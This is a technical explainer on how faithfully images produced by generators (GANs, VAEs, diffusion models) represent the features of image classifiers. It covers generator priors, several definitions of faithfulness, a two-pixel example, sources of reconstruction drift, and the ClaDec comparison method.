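# Faithfulness of generated images used to explain neural network features

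## How do image generators turn a network's features into pictures?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and outputs a label, such as the species of a bird. It has many layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new numbers. To find out what a classifier has learned, researchers have to interpret these intermediate numbers. One way, in use since the mid-2010s, is to pass them to an image generator, a second model that produces a picture from them. The picture is meant to show what the classifier responded to, but some of what appears in it comes from the generator's own training on images and not from the classifier.

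An activation is the output of one unit in a layer for a given image. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells at its last convolutional block, with 2,048 numbers in each cell. That is about 100,000 activations from a single layer, and nobody can interpret them directly.

A feature is anything in those activations that responds to some property of the image. It can be a single unit, a direction (a fixed weighted mix of many units), or a subspace (several directions together). A feature becomes a concept when someone presents it to people as a meaningful part of an explanation. For example, *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) splits the ConvNeXt classifier's activations for photographs of indigo buntings into three subspaces and matches them with the sky, the bird's head and breast, and the branches and leaves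 around the bird.

Pictures help with that matching because many of the algorithms that find concepts work without labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. For each photograph, it gives the strength of every entry, but the entries have no names. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) strengthened entry 4443 of one such dictionary in several photographs and generated new pictures, in which more green herbs appeared.

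### What photographs and heatmaps leave open

Researchers more often interpret a feature without a generator. They run a large collection of photographs through the explained network (the classifier or encoder whose features they want to understand) and select the ones that activate the feature most. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes this as the existing approach even when a language model interprets the feature. The model receives the top images, sometimes with the active regions emphasised, and writes a description.

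A photograph has many properties at once. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) point out in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* that a unit that responds strongly to a picture of a bird on a branch may be responding to the bird or to the branch. They add that the top nine images, the number usually shown, may reflect only one of several kinds of thing that activate the unit. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents an automatic method for describing units, partly supports this. Its descriptions fitted images from the top 0.1% quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% began to show rather different things. This may be partly because the image collection held few examples of each high-level concept.

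A heatmap helps show whether a feature responds to the bird or the branch. It marks the parts of a photograph where the feature is active, usually coarsely, because a grid of perhaps 7 by 7 cells has to cover the whole image. It cannot show which property of the marked area matters, since colour, texture and shape all occupy the same pixels. Gu and colleagues show two dictionary entries that are active on nearly the same bird photographs and in nearly the same regions, although one is associated with the presence of a pattern and the other with its density.

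They also tested how much different images help predict a feature's activation. They showed GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, two photographs chosen for their similarity and asked which one activates a given feature more. Guessing would be right half the time. Given the feature's top images and their active regions, the model was right in 66.3% of cases on one set of North American birds. Adding generated pictures of the feature turned down and up raised this to 68.2%. When ordinary photographs that barely activate the feature replaced the generated pictures, accuracy was 73.0%, and everything together gave 74.8%. The generated pictures therefore carry information that the photographs lack, but only a modest amount in this test. Anyone who has only looked at top images should probably look at photographs that barely activate the feature before turning to generated ones.

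### Generators and their priors

A generator produces an image from a vector or array of numbers, its latent code. Three families matter here.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, the discriminator classifies images as generated or real, and training adjusts the generator until the discriminator often misclassifies its images. A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which maps each image to a small region of possible latent codes, and a decoder, which rebuilds the image from a code in that region. Training also pulls the codes towards a simple standard distribution, so decoding a new code drawn from that distribution produces a new image. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in noisy images. It generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, usually guided by a text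 prompt or other input.

GANs and variational autoencoders tend to have compact latent codes in which a small change produces a small, sensible change in the image, so they are well suited to changing one concept at a time. Diffusion models often produce better images, but Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues (2024), in *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models*, judged it difficult to find equally convenient directions in their latent codes. Later work has mostly changed the activations that steer the diffusion model instead of its latent code.

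Training gives generators of every family a strong bias towards images like those they trained on. This bias, called the generator prior, is what a generator has learned about which images are likely, and the generator uses it to fill in whatever its input leaves open. For example, in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) computed simple image descriptors from greyscale copies of photographs, then trained networks to rebuild the colour originals from those descriptors. The descriptors held no colour information, so all the colour in the rebuilt images came from the prior. Grass, trees, sea and sky were quite often the right colour, but other areas, such as people, stayed grey in places, and occasionally a colour was wrong.

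Turning features into a picture requires a prior. A classifier discards much of the information in an image, so many different images, including ones that look like nothing in nature, produce the same activations, and the prior is needed to choose among them. The 2015 networks in effect averaged over all the natural images that could have produced the given features, so their pictures were blurred wherever the features left the image undetermined. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) added two things to the training: a discriminator, which favours the most realistic candidate, and a comparison of features alongside the comparison of pixels. The resulting pictures are sharp and far easier to look at, but they show definite detail even where the features do not determine it, whereas the earlier blur marked those places.

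### Decoding, editing and searching

When there is an original photograph, the methods share one pipeline:

x → h = f(x) → x̃ = G(T(h))

Here x is the original image, f is the explained network up to a chosen layer, and h is the set of activations at that layer. G is the generator. T is a translator, typically a small trained network, that converts the activations into a latent code for G. It is needed because the two models were trained separately, so their internal values do not correspond. In a diffusion model, the translated activations steer the generation and the starting noise is a second input, so the same h can yield several pictures.

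The simplest use of an image generator is decoding. The researcher runs a photograph through the explained network, records the activations, translates them and generates an image. This image is called the reconstruction, x̃, and any difference between it and the original is called drift. How much the drift matters depends on the purpose. Neukirch and colleagues, for example, decode with a diffusion model and aim to match the original's activations, not its pixels.

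Parekh and colleagues explain a ResNet50 that classifies 200 kinds of birds. Given a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, for example, their system uses the network's hidden layers to compute the strengths of 256 concepts, each as a map of 3 by 3 values, and a helper code of the same total size that serves only to improve the reconstruction. A translator turns these 4,608 numbers into a latent code for a GAN trained to draw birds, and the GAN produces an image of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values. The image has about 43 values for each input number, so the GAN must supply the remaining detail from what it learned about birds in training.

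The generated image is recognisably a picture of the same sort of bird, but it differs from the photograph. Over the test photographs, the mean squared error is 0.161 on a scale where pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a typical error is about a fifth of the way from black to white. All of this error is drift, because nobody has changed a concept yet.

The second use is the concept edit. The researcher changes the activation of one concept, leaves the others as they are, and generates again. Parekh and colleagues multiply the chosen activation by a factor λ, so that λ = 1 gives back the plain reconstruction and λ = 0 removes the concept. Neukirch and colleagues cut it to a quarter, and they start the diffusion model from the same random noise both times, so that chance does not add differences of its own. With a sparse autoencoder the edit can go straight into the activations:

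h′ = h + (γ − 1) z w

where z is the strength of the dictionary entry, w its direction among the activations, and γ the factor. Gu and colleagues chose this form because a sparse autoencoder rebuilds activations imperfectly. By adding only the change to the original activations, they keep the autoencoder's other errors out of the picture.

For the cowbird, Parekh and colleagues raised one concept to λ = 4, and the red eye grew larger. They named the concept "Red-eye" based on such pictures. A factor of 4 is at the upper end of what they found reliable by inspection, because much stronger edits push the latent code far from the generator's average and degrade the output.

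There are now three images of one bird: the photograph, the reconstruction and the edited version. The edited version should be compared with the reconstruction, as all three groups do. The edited version differs from the photograph because of both the edit and the drift, so a viewer who compared those two might attribute to the concept a change of plumage or background that was already there at λ = 1. Comparing with the reconstruction does hide the drift, however. In several figures by Gu and colleagues, the column headed "original" holds unedited reconstructions, as the captions state, and a reader who skips the captions will take them for photographs.

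The third use has no original at all. The researcher picks a unit and searches for an image that activates it strongly, a procedure with the name activation maximisation. Without a generator, the search changes pixels directly and often ends in patterns of fine noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one that looks like nothing in particular and that a classifier labels "bell pepper". With a generator, the search runs over latent codes instead:

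z* = arg max [ a(G(z)) − R(z) ]

The method starts from some code z, generates the image G(z), feeds it to the explained network and reads off the unit's activation a. It then computes how each number in the code would have to change to raise that activation, takes a small step in that direction, and repeats. The penalty R keeps the code within the range that the generator handles well. The search can reach only images the generator can produce. Newer variants use a diffusion model and search for a prompt, but *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) objects that representing what the unit responds to as a prompt loses information.

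### Two sources for one picture

In all three uses, the explained network and the generator both contribute to every picture, and the picture doesn't show which contributed what. For example, when Parekh and colleagues turned up one concept in photographs of faces, the eyes squinted more and the beard grew. They attributed both changes to the concept, which may well cover both. But squints and beards may also have occurred together in the GAN's training images, so that it draws them together whatever the concept encodes. The images would look the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the classifier uses both features.

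Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a concept is hard to visualise if the generator cannot draw the property it encodes. If an edit changes nothing visible, the concept may have no effect, or the generator may be unable to draw what it encodes.

A better generator does not remove the difficulty and may make it worse, because its additions look as natural as the rest of the image. Nguyen and colleagues raised this as an open problem in 2019, noting that a powerful prior raises the risk of a misleading picture and that it is unclear whether a given detail comes from the prior, the network under study or both. Similarly, the viewer of the cowbird cannot tell from the three images, however closely they look, whether a difference comes from the network or the generator.

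## What can such a picture be faithful to?

Viewers cannot tell by looking which parts of a picture come from the network and which come from the generator, so most papers that generate pictures of features report some score for fidelity or faithfulness. The papers use these words for at least four different things, and a picture can score perfectly on three of them and still mislead viewers about which properties the network uses.

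### Four kinds of faithfulness

Input fidelity is how closely the reconstruction matches the original photograph:

d(x, x̃)

Here d is any distance between two images, such as the mean squared error over their pixels. The formula does not include the network being explained, so an exact copy of the original image would get a perfect score.

Representation fidelity compares activations. The researcher runs the reconstruction back through the explained network and checks whether it produces the same numbers at the chosen layer as the photograph did:

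‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖

Output agreement compares only the final probabilities. If q stands for the layers after the chosen one, which turn activations into a probability for each label, the measure is

KL( q(f(x)) ‖ q(f(x̃)) )

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. Some researchers check only whether the most probable label stays the same, which is a much weaker test.

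Causal faithfulness is about the properties that the picture presents as important. Suppose that turning up a concept makes a bird's eye redder, and the viewer concludes that the concept responds to red eyes. To check this, someone has to change the colour of the eye in an image, change nothing else, and see whether the concept's activation moves:

Δ_A = | a(x_A) − a(x) |

where a is the concept's activation and x_A is the image with only property A changed. Δ_A should be large for the properties that the picture shows as part of the concept, and close to zero for those it leaves alone. The same test works with the network's output in place of a. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026), which deals with explanations of emotions in faces, includes both halves of the test under the names sensitivity and invariance.

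The test is hard to carry out because x_A should still be a realistic image. *Counterfactual Evaluation for Explainable AI* (2021) points out that erasing part of an input can produce something unlike the model's training data, which makes the measurement of faithfulness inaccurate.

An exact copy of the photograph produces the same activations and therefore the same output, so perfect input fidelity guarantees perfect representation fidelity and output agreement. A nearly exact copy can still produce different activations and a different output. *Looking in the Mirror* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator trained to change a classifier's label while keeping the picture close to the original. The generator learned to add noise that people cannot see but that changes the label. Its pictures stayed close to the original and got the intended label, but they explained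 very little.

Activations can also be close while the outputs are not. To a first approximation, a small error δ in the activations changes the output by ∇q · δ, so its effect depends on both its size and how steeply the output changes in its direction. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) compared methods that approximate a classifier's activations with a mix of 25 concepts. On ImageNet photographs, an older method, ICE, had a smaller error in the activations than their own method (0.296 against 0.497) but a larger divergence in the predictions (0.359 against 0.220). For photographs of trains, all of which the classifier had labelled correctly, the approximate activations from another older method, CRAFT, gave the right label only 40% of the time. For photographs of English springer spaniels, both older methods kept the right label but shifted the other probabilities considerably.

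Agreement in the output is even weaker evidence of what a picture explains. In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits and used three methods to alter an image of a nine until the classifier labelled it a seven. Images altered in this way are called counterfactual explanations. One result was almost indistinguishable from the original nine. Another looked like a nine with meaningless noise on it. The third came from a search over the latent codes of a variational autoencoder and looked like a reasonable seven. The classifier gave all three a very high probability of being a seven, so its output can't be used to choose between them.

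### Why decoding has no single right answer

Because many images produce the same activations, there is usually no one image that a set of activations stands for. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, demonstrated this with the 1,000 numbers that a classifier computes just before its final probabilities. They started from random noise and searched for an image that gives the same numbers h as a chosen photograph:

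x* = arg min [ ‖f(x) − h‖² + λR(x) ]

R is a penalty on images that look unnatural, for instance because neighbouring pixels differ too much, and λ sets its weight. The paper shows five different reconstructions of one photograph that are practically equivalent to the classifier. This is to be expected, since an image for this classifier has around 150,000 pixel values and the search has to match only 1,000 numbers. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that if λ is zero, the result does not even resemble a natural image.

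A generator with a learned prior has to pick from the same set of images. An ideal one returns image x with probability

p(x | h) = p(x) / Σ p(x′), if f(x) = h, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over all images x′ with f(x′) = h, and p is the generator prior. The network determines which images are in the set, and the prior determines how often each of them comes up. In this notation, the average that the 2015 networks of Dosovitskiy and Brox return is E[x | h].

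The choice of prior can change what a researcher concludes about the network. Mahendran and Vedaldi used their simple penalty to make pictures from the upper layers of the AlexNet classifier, and these pictures lost the colours and positions of objects. Dosovitskiy and Brox used a learned prior on the same network, and their pictures kept the colours and rough positions. They concluded that the upper layers are much less invariant to colour and position than one might expect. Both results can be right, because the activations may hold enough information to guess the colours of an ordinary photograph even though images with quite different colours match those activations nearly as well.

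### An example with two pixels

A two-pixel image can show how the prior affects an explanation. Each pixel is black (0) or white (1). In the data, the first pixel is white half the time, and the second pixel matches it in 90% of images. So (0, 0) and (1, 1) each make up 45% of the data, while (0, 1) and (1, 0) each make up 5%. The network's output is the value of the first pixel, f(x) = x₁. The original image is (1, 0), which is rare in the data.

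The activation is 1. Two images produce that activation, (1, 0) and (1, 1), and an ideal generator picks between them according to how common they are:

p( (1, 1) | h = 1 ) = 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9

In 90% of draws, then, the reconstruction is (1, 1). The input's second pixel was black, so the reconstruction gets that pixel wrong, but it matches the activation exactly because (1, 1) gives 1 when fed back through the network. The network's output also matches. More training would not correct the second pixel, since the activation carries no information about it beyond what the first pixel suggests.

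Now suppose the researcher sets the activation to 0 and keeps the random seed the same. In 90% of draws the edited picture is (0, 0). How often the second pixel flips between the reconstruction and the edited picture depends on how the generator uses its seed:

- If the seed settles whether the two pixels agree, the second pixel flips every time.
- If the seed is a random number between 0 and 1, and the second pixel is white whenever that number falls below the probability of white (0.9 before the edit, 0.1 after it), the second pixel flips in 80% of draws.

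Other designs fall between 80% and 100%. In most cases, the viewer sees (1, 1) change to (0, 0) and concludes that the feature responds to both pixels. But the network never reads the second pixel, so Δ for that pixel is zero. The picture presents a correlation in the data as part of the feature. Fixing the seed, as Neukirch and colleagues do, does not help, because the prior causes this difference.

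If the original had been (1, 1) and the generator had drawn (1, 1), the reconstruction would have had no error in the pixels, the activation or the output. The edit would still have flipped the second pixel in at least eight draws out of nine. So perfect input fidelity, representation fidelity and output agreement together do not imply causal faithfulness.

Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. A generator that returns the average image gives (1, 0.9) before the edit and (0, 0.1) after it, so the second pixel goes from nearly white to nearly black. A viewer could take the grey as a sign that the second pixel is uncertain, but would still see it respond to the edit.

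Something similar happens with real images. The 2015 networks filled in missing colours, and a network can also fill in brightness. Dosovitskiy and Brox rebuilt photographs from HOG, a hand-designed descriptor that records the directions of edges and, because of how it scales them, should hold no information about absolute brightness. Dark regions still came out dark. Multiplying the input's pixel values by 10 or by 0.1 hardly changed the rebuilt image, so its brightness did not reflect the input's absolute brightness. They guess that the network infers brightness from the pattern of edges and from what the image seems to contain. This works on ordinary photographs, so a viewer who saw only those would probably conclude that HOG records brightness.

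The change from (1, 1) to (0, 0) correctly shows what usually accompanies the feature in the data, but it is a mistake to take it as showing what the network reads.

### How published definitions differ

Parekh and colleagues list two kinds of fidelity among the goals of their system, VisCoIN, and both are properties of the concept strengths, not of the picture. "Fidelity to output" means that a simple final layer can predict the classifier's output from the concept strengths. "Fidelity to input" means that a decoder can rebuild the photograph from them. Training also includes a term for the picture, which rewards agreement between the classifier's outputs for the reconstruction and for the photograph. A separate score, which involves removing concepts, measures causal faithfulness. Because of the helper code, a VisCoIN picture can resemble the photograph in ways unrelated to the concepts.

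Kori, Glocker and Toni (2022), in *GLANCE*, address the problem of the two sources directly. Their explanations depend on both the classifier and the data, and they count an explanation as faithful if the classifier contributes more to it than the data do. They object that most earlier methods train a generator from scratch, which makes the explanations more faithful to the dataset than to the classifier. To measure a contribution they use information flow. For activations a and explanations b, with sums in place of their integrals, it is

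I(A → B) = Σ p(a) Σ p(b | do(a)) log [ p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′)) ]

The expression do(a) means that someone sets the activations to a directly instead of waiting for an image that produces them. The flow is zero if this makes no difference to the explanation. Kori and colleagues argue that in their system the flow equals the ordinary mutual information between activations and explanations, and they scale it to get an index:

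index = I(A; B) / √( H(A) H(B) )

where H is entropy, the average amount of information in each quantity.

The criterion is a good one, but the index does not test it. The index has no term for the data's contribution, so it cannot show that the classifier's contribution is larger. In the two-pixel example, a stronger correlation between the pixels in the data raises the index. The activation holds 1 bit of information, all of which can be recovered from the picture. The picture holds 1 bit for the first pixel and another 0.47 for the second, so the index is 1/√1.47, or about 0.83. If the pixels were unrelated in the data, the index would be 0.71. If they always agreed, it would be 1, the highest possible value, even though every edit would then also change a pixel that the network never reads.

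Kori and colleagues report an average index of 0.97 over 1,000 explanations, against 0.22 to 0.92 for four existing methods. These figures appear to be for feature-importance scores, not generated pictures, although Kori and colleagues say the same index applies to pictures. They also describe their reconstructions as images as the classifier perceives them, containing only what matters for its decision. The training does not guarantee this, because it uses a discriminator and a term that favours closeness to the original, and both encourage the generator to fill in things that the classifier ignores.

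Altmeyer and colleagues define faithfulness for counterfactuals, and set it beside plausibility:

plausible: x′ ~ p(x | y)
faithful: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y)

A counterfactual x′ for label y is plausible if it could have come from the real images with that label. It is faithful if it could have come from the distribution that the classifier's own parameters θ imply. Sampling from that distribution doesn't require a generator. The sampling procedure starts from a random image, repeatedly adjusts it to raise the classifier's score for y, and adds a little noise at each step. One measure of unfaithfulness is the average distance between the counterfactual and a set of such samples.

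In principle, this definition exposes the error in the two-pixel example. The network's score does not depend on the second pixel, so samples for a first pixel of 0 would be (0, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. A generator that returns (0, 0) in 90% of draws does not match them, but the mismatch shows up only over many draws. A single picture of (0, 0) is on average as far from the samples as a picture of (0, 1), so the distance measure would not reveal the error.

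Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) adopt this definition, saying that a counterfactual should be consistent with what the classifier has learned about the data. On their interpretation, a classifier learns an arrangement of features and a set of boundaries between labels, and a faithful picture should correspond to both. They measure something narrower. They choose the activations that the edited picture should have, generate it, run it through the classifier, and record how far its activations and label probabilities are from the intended ones. This measures what we call representation fidelity and output agreement for an edited picture, and the misleading (0, 0) would show no error on either.

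### Should the picture look like the photograph?

These definitions differ partly because researchers want different things from the picture. Parekh and colleagues want it to look like the input, because people who cannot recognise the photograph in the reconstruction cannot tell what an edit has changed. They also think that having to rebuild the input makes the concepts encode something meaningful about the image. Chowdhury and colleagues want a resemblance too, because a clinician wants to know how a particular patient's scan would look if the disease were present. A scan that matches the classifier's activations but might belong to somebody else is of little use for that. When they generated pictures from the classifier's final features alone, the larger images came out blurry or artificial, so they let the generator use features from earlier layers too.

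Others want the picture to show only what the network kept. Mahendran and Vedaldi used only a generic penalty for this reason. The differences among their five reconstructions are informative because they show where the classifier has discarded information. Dosovitskiy and Brox likewise interpret the blur in their pictures as a sign of discarded information. Altmeyer and colleagues add that when a separate generative model learns what realistic images look like, the result may be convincing even if the classifier has not learned this. They want counterfactuals to be only as plausible as what the classifier has learned can support.

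*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) discusses systems in which a text generator, trained on explanations that people wrote, explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to be plausible, but nothing makes them faithful. The paper's example of the harm is a judge who believes such an explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. An image generator trained on photographs has much the same problem, because its pictures will tend to look plausible whether or not they are faithful to the feature.

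Which side is right depends on whether the picture is a reconstruction or an edit. In the earlier example, where the original is (1, 0), a generator can return (1, 0) reliably only if it gets the second pixel from somewhere other than the activation. That picture misrepresents what the network kept, because it shows the second pixel as black when the network has no record of its value. Showing both (1, 0) and (1, 1) would be more accurate.

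For an edit, however, the extra information helps. If the generator copies the second pixel from the original, setting the activation to 0 turns (1, 0) into (0, 0). Only the first pixel changes, and the viewer correctly concludes that the feature depends only on the first pixel. But if the feature depended on both pixels, the same copying would still keep the second pixel fixed, and the viewer would wrongly reach the same conclusion. Telling the two cases apart still requires changing the second pixel alone and checking whether the activation changes.

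## Why does a regenerated image differ from the original?

In the two-pixel example, the reconstruction got the second pixel wrong because the network had never recorded it. A reconstruction of a real photograph can go wrong in more ways. With a concept dictionary included, the pipeline is

x → h → c → z → x̃

where h stands for the activations, c for the concept strengths and z for the generator's latent code. The network discards information on the way to h, and the dictionary drops more on the way to c. The translator can then compute the wrong z, and there may be no z from which the generator produces the photograph. If the generator also takes random noise, x̃ changes from one draw to the next. All five effects appear as drift, but only the loss between x and h is a property of the explained network.

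### What the network discarded

Information missing from the representation is replaced by blur or by typical detail from the prior. Even simple decoders produce more typical images when they decode late layers. *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (2021) shows this for an eight-layer network trained on pictures of clothing. Pictures decoded from the seventh and eighth layers lacked the original patterns, logos and shoe straps, and the items resembled standard examples of their class. Items that the network misclassified turned into items of the wrong class.

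Differences between the regenerated image and the original are useful because they can show which details a layer has lost. If a layer no longer encodes a detail such as a shoe strap, later layers cannot use it unless a connection bypasses that layer. A detail that remains in the activations may still have no effect on the label.

Counting activations does not show how much information a network has discarded. The image encoder SigLIP turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 14 by 14 cells of 768 numbers, or 150,528 numbers in total. The picture has the same number of pixel values, yet pictures decoded from SigLIP's output do not exactly match the originals. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) trained decoders of the same design on SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2, which has the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match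 images with texts, whereas SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and predict masked parts of images, among other tasks. Reconstructions from SigLIP2 were significantly more similar to the originals at all four resolutions tested. SigLIP2 was itself one of the two networks used to measure similarity, but the other, CLIP, gave the same result.

### What the dictionary dropped

A concept dictionary cannot pass on information that its entries leave out, so the regenerated image may lack some of the original's detail. The image then looks much as it would if the network had discarded that information, but the network still has it and may use it. A viewer who concludes that the classifier ignores the missing detail may therefore be wrong.

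Schneider and Vlachos (2022) show an extreme case of such a loss in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*. They trained a decoder on only 2% of the neurons in one layer of a clothing classifier. When none of those neurons was closely related to an item's class, the decoder produced faint overlays, such as a sneaker blended with a pair of trousers. Decoders that received the whole layer produced recognisable items.

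To check whether the dictionary has lost information, researchers can generate one picture from the full activations and another from the dictionary's concepts alone, training a separate translator for each. If a detail appears only in the first picture, the dictionary probably dropped it.

### Errors in the translation

The translator learns from a limited set of images. Allakhverdov and colleagues warn that their decoder, which translates and draws in one step, may produce inconsistent or implausible pictures from activations unlike those in its training data. This matters most for concept edits, which can create activations that no photograph produces. A translation step can also discard information by design. To suppress outliers, Allakhverdov and colleagues scale the activations in each cell to a length of 1, so the decoder never receives their overall strength. If a detail depends on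 that strength, its absence from the picture doesn't show that the encoder lost it.

A translation error may not look like an error because, given a slightly wrong code, a good generator still produces a natural-looking image of something slightly different, such as the same bird in another posture.

How visible the error becomes depends on its direction as well as its size. Du, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders*, work this out for decoders that draw images from the features of a frozen encoder. Let δ be the error in the code, and let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each pixel per unit change in each latent number. For a small error,

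G(z + δ) − G(z) ≈ Jδ

Squaring both sides and averaging over many errors gives

E‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖² ≈ tr(JᵀJ C), with C = E[δδᵀ]

C describes how large the errors tend to be in each direction of the latent space, and JᵀJ how sensitive the generator is in each direction. The trace, tr, adds up the products:

tr(JᵀJ C) = Σ sᵢ² eᵢ²

Here sᵢ is the factor by which the generator stretches direction i, and eᵢ² is the mean squared error in that direction.

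Suppose a code has two numbers, and the generator stretches the first by a factor of 8 and leaves the second unchanged. A squared latent error of 0.02 produces a squared pixel error of 0.02 if it falls entirely on the second number, but 8² × 0.02 = 1.28 if it falls entirely on the first. Training a translator to minimise plain latent error penalises both errors equally.

Du and colleagues found a decoder that was too sensitive to changes in its input. It reconstructed images from the average of 23 layers of the DINOv3 encoder, and leaving one shallow layer out of the average lowered PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel accuracy, by up to 3 decibels. A drop of 3 decibels means that the squared error doubles. When they trained a decoder on averages of random subsets of the layers, the drop shrank to less than half a decibel. Most of the damage had therefore come from the decoder's sensitivity,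 not from missing information.

They also had a diffusion model generate 50,000 codes and ran the same codes through both decoders. The new decoder lowered the FID, which measures the distance between the statistics of the generated images and those of real ones, from 3.01 to 2.21. With guidance, a sampling technique that they think keeps the codes closer to those of real photographs, both decoders scored 1.25. The FID compares whole sets of images, so these figures don't show whether any one image came closer to a particular photograph.

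The expansion holds only for small errors, and not every latent error visibly damages the image. *Readout Representation* (2025) perturbed the features of the VGG19 classifier and then searched for images that matched the perturbed features. In early to middle layers, the images stayed faithful even under substantial perturbation. Because this method searches for each image, a translator and generator that run only once may tolerate much less error.

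### What the generator cannot draw

Some drift comes from the generator alone and would remain even if the network, the dictionary and the translator were perfect. Generators often have trouble with small text, fine texture and anything rare in their training data, and they replace these with something smoother or more common.

A larger generator can reproduce the original more closely. In *DGAE*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the encoder's design fixed and enlarged the diffusion decoder from 122 million to 491 million parameters. PSNR rose from 24.60 to 25.56 decibels, or about a fifth less squared error. They appear to have retrained the encoder each time, so the gain may not come entirely from the decoder. But enlarging the encoder of a conventional autoencoder hardly improved reconstruction in their tests.

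To measure what a generator cannot draw, a researcher can leave out the explained network and search the latent codes directly for the best match to the photograph:

F(x) = min d(x, G(z)), over all codes z

F(x) is the generator floor. The search includes the code that the translator produces, so the reconstruction error d(x, x̃) can't be lower than F(x). Only the excess, d(x, x̃) − F(x), can come from the activations, the dictionary or the translation.

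For example, Parekh and colleagues report a mean squared error of 0.161 for their bird images. Suppose a search over the GAN's codes brought the average error down to 0.10 (an invented figure). Then at least 0.061 of the error would come from steps before the generator. The amount could be larger, because the search may miss the best codes and so overestimate the lowest error the generator can reach.

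If the generator cannot draw a ring on a bird's leg, the ring will be missing whether or not the classifier recorded it, so the floor does not show that the classifier kept every detail the generator fails to draw. The floor also depends on the distance d, and the code that gives the smallest pixel error may not give the image that looks most similar. With a diffusion model, the search should cover only the input that the translator controls. The starting noise has as many values as the array that the model turns into the image, so a search that includes the noise could store much of the photograph there and make the floor look too low.

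Neuroscientists use a quicker check in brain decoding, where the brain takes the place of the explained network. A person looks at a photograph, a translator predicts the photograph's latent features from the person's brain activity, and a generator produces an image from those features. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) describes a "recovery check", which replaces the predicted features with the true ones, computed from the photograph itself. If the generator still cannot reproduce the photograph, better brain data will not help. According to the review *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), text-guided methods return images with similar content but a different appearance, whereas methods that search for an image with matching features pass the check. The true features may not be the best code for the generator, so the check may overestimate the generator's minimum error.

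### Random sampling

Drawing one of the possible images at random, as the ideal generator in the two-pixel example does, makes the picture sharp but increases its error. On average,

E‖x − x̃‖² = 2 E‖x − E[x | h]‖²

because the original and the reconstruction are then two independent draws from the same set of possible images. The squared error is twice that of the blurred average. In the two-pixel example with an activation of 1, the average image has an expected squared error of 0.09 in the second pixel, and a sampled image has 0.18. The sampled image looks more convincing and is less accurate.

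When a researcher changes the seed, the details that vary are ones the generator was free to choose. Details that stay the same may come from the activations or from the prior, which gives nearly every picture of the sea a blue sky. Researchers can also use the formula to test the generator. With an ideal generator, two reconstructions of one photograph are on average as far from each other as each is from the photograph. If they are consistently closer to each other, the generator has a systematic error that more draws will not remove.

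A regenerated image is weaker evidence of faithfulness when it is the best of many draws. *Seeing Without Seeing* reports that people have obtained convincing reconstructions even from randomised brain data by sampling repeatedly and keeping the best result.

### The error budget

For a given distance, let A be the average error of pictures generated from the full activations, and B the average error of pictures generated from the concepts. With F as the average floor,

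B = F + (A − F) + (B − A)

F comes from the generator, and B − A comes from the dictionary. A − F combines the effect of information the network discarded with the translator's errors. It also includes error from sampling if the generator samples. Researchers most want to know how much of A − F comes from the network, and measuring that requires a second system for comparison.

### ClaDec and its reference autoencoder

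In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) present ClaDec, short for classifier-decoder, a method that compares reconstructions from a classifier with those from a reference autoencoder. They freeze a trained classifier and train a decoder to rebuild the input image from one of its layers. The reference autoencoder has the same architecture, with the classifier's layers as its encoder, but they train its encoder and decoder together, only for reconstruction.

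An explanation consists of three images: the original, one regenerated from the classifier's layer and one regenerated from the reference. If a detail is missing from both regenerated pictures, the cause may be the decoder or the data. Researchers should attribute a difference from the original to the classifier only if the reference picture does not share it. For example, the reference pictures of handbags kept the original shades of grey, but the classifier's pictures did not. Schneider and Vlachos conclude that the classifier does not rely on exact shades.

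The decoder's full loss is

(1 − α) Σ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + α L(C(x̃), y)

The sum measures the pixel error. L is the frozen classifier C's classification loss on the reconstruction, y is the true label, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The reference uses only the pixel error.

Schneider and Vlachos regard pictures made with a higher α as more faithful to the classifier but harder to understand. For a VGG classifier, raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the pixel error only from 7.49 to 8.35. At α = 1 the error was 285.5, and people could not recognise the objects. A higher α also weakens the comparison with the reference, because it trains the decoder to draw whatever makes the classifier give the right label, and the reference has no such training. A difference between the two pictures may then come from the decoder's training rather than from the activations.

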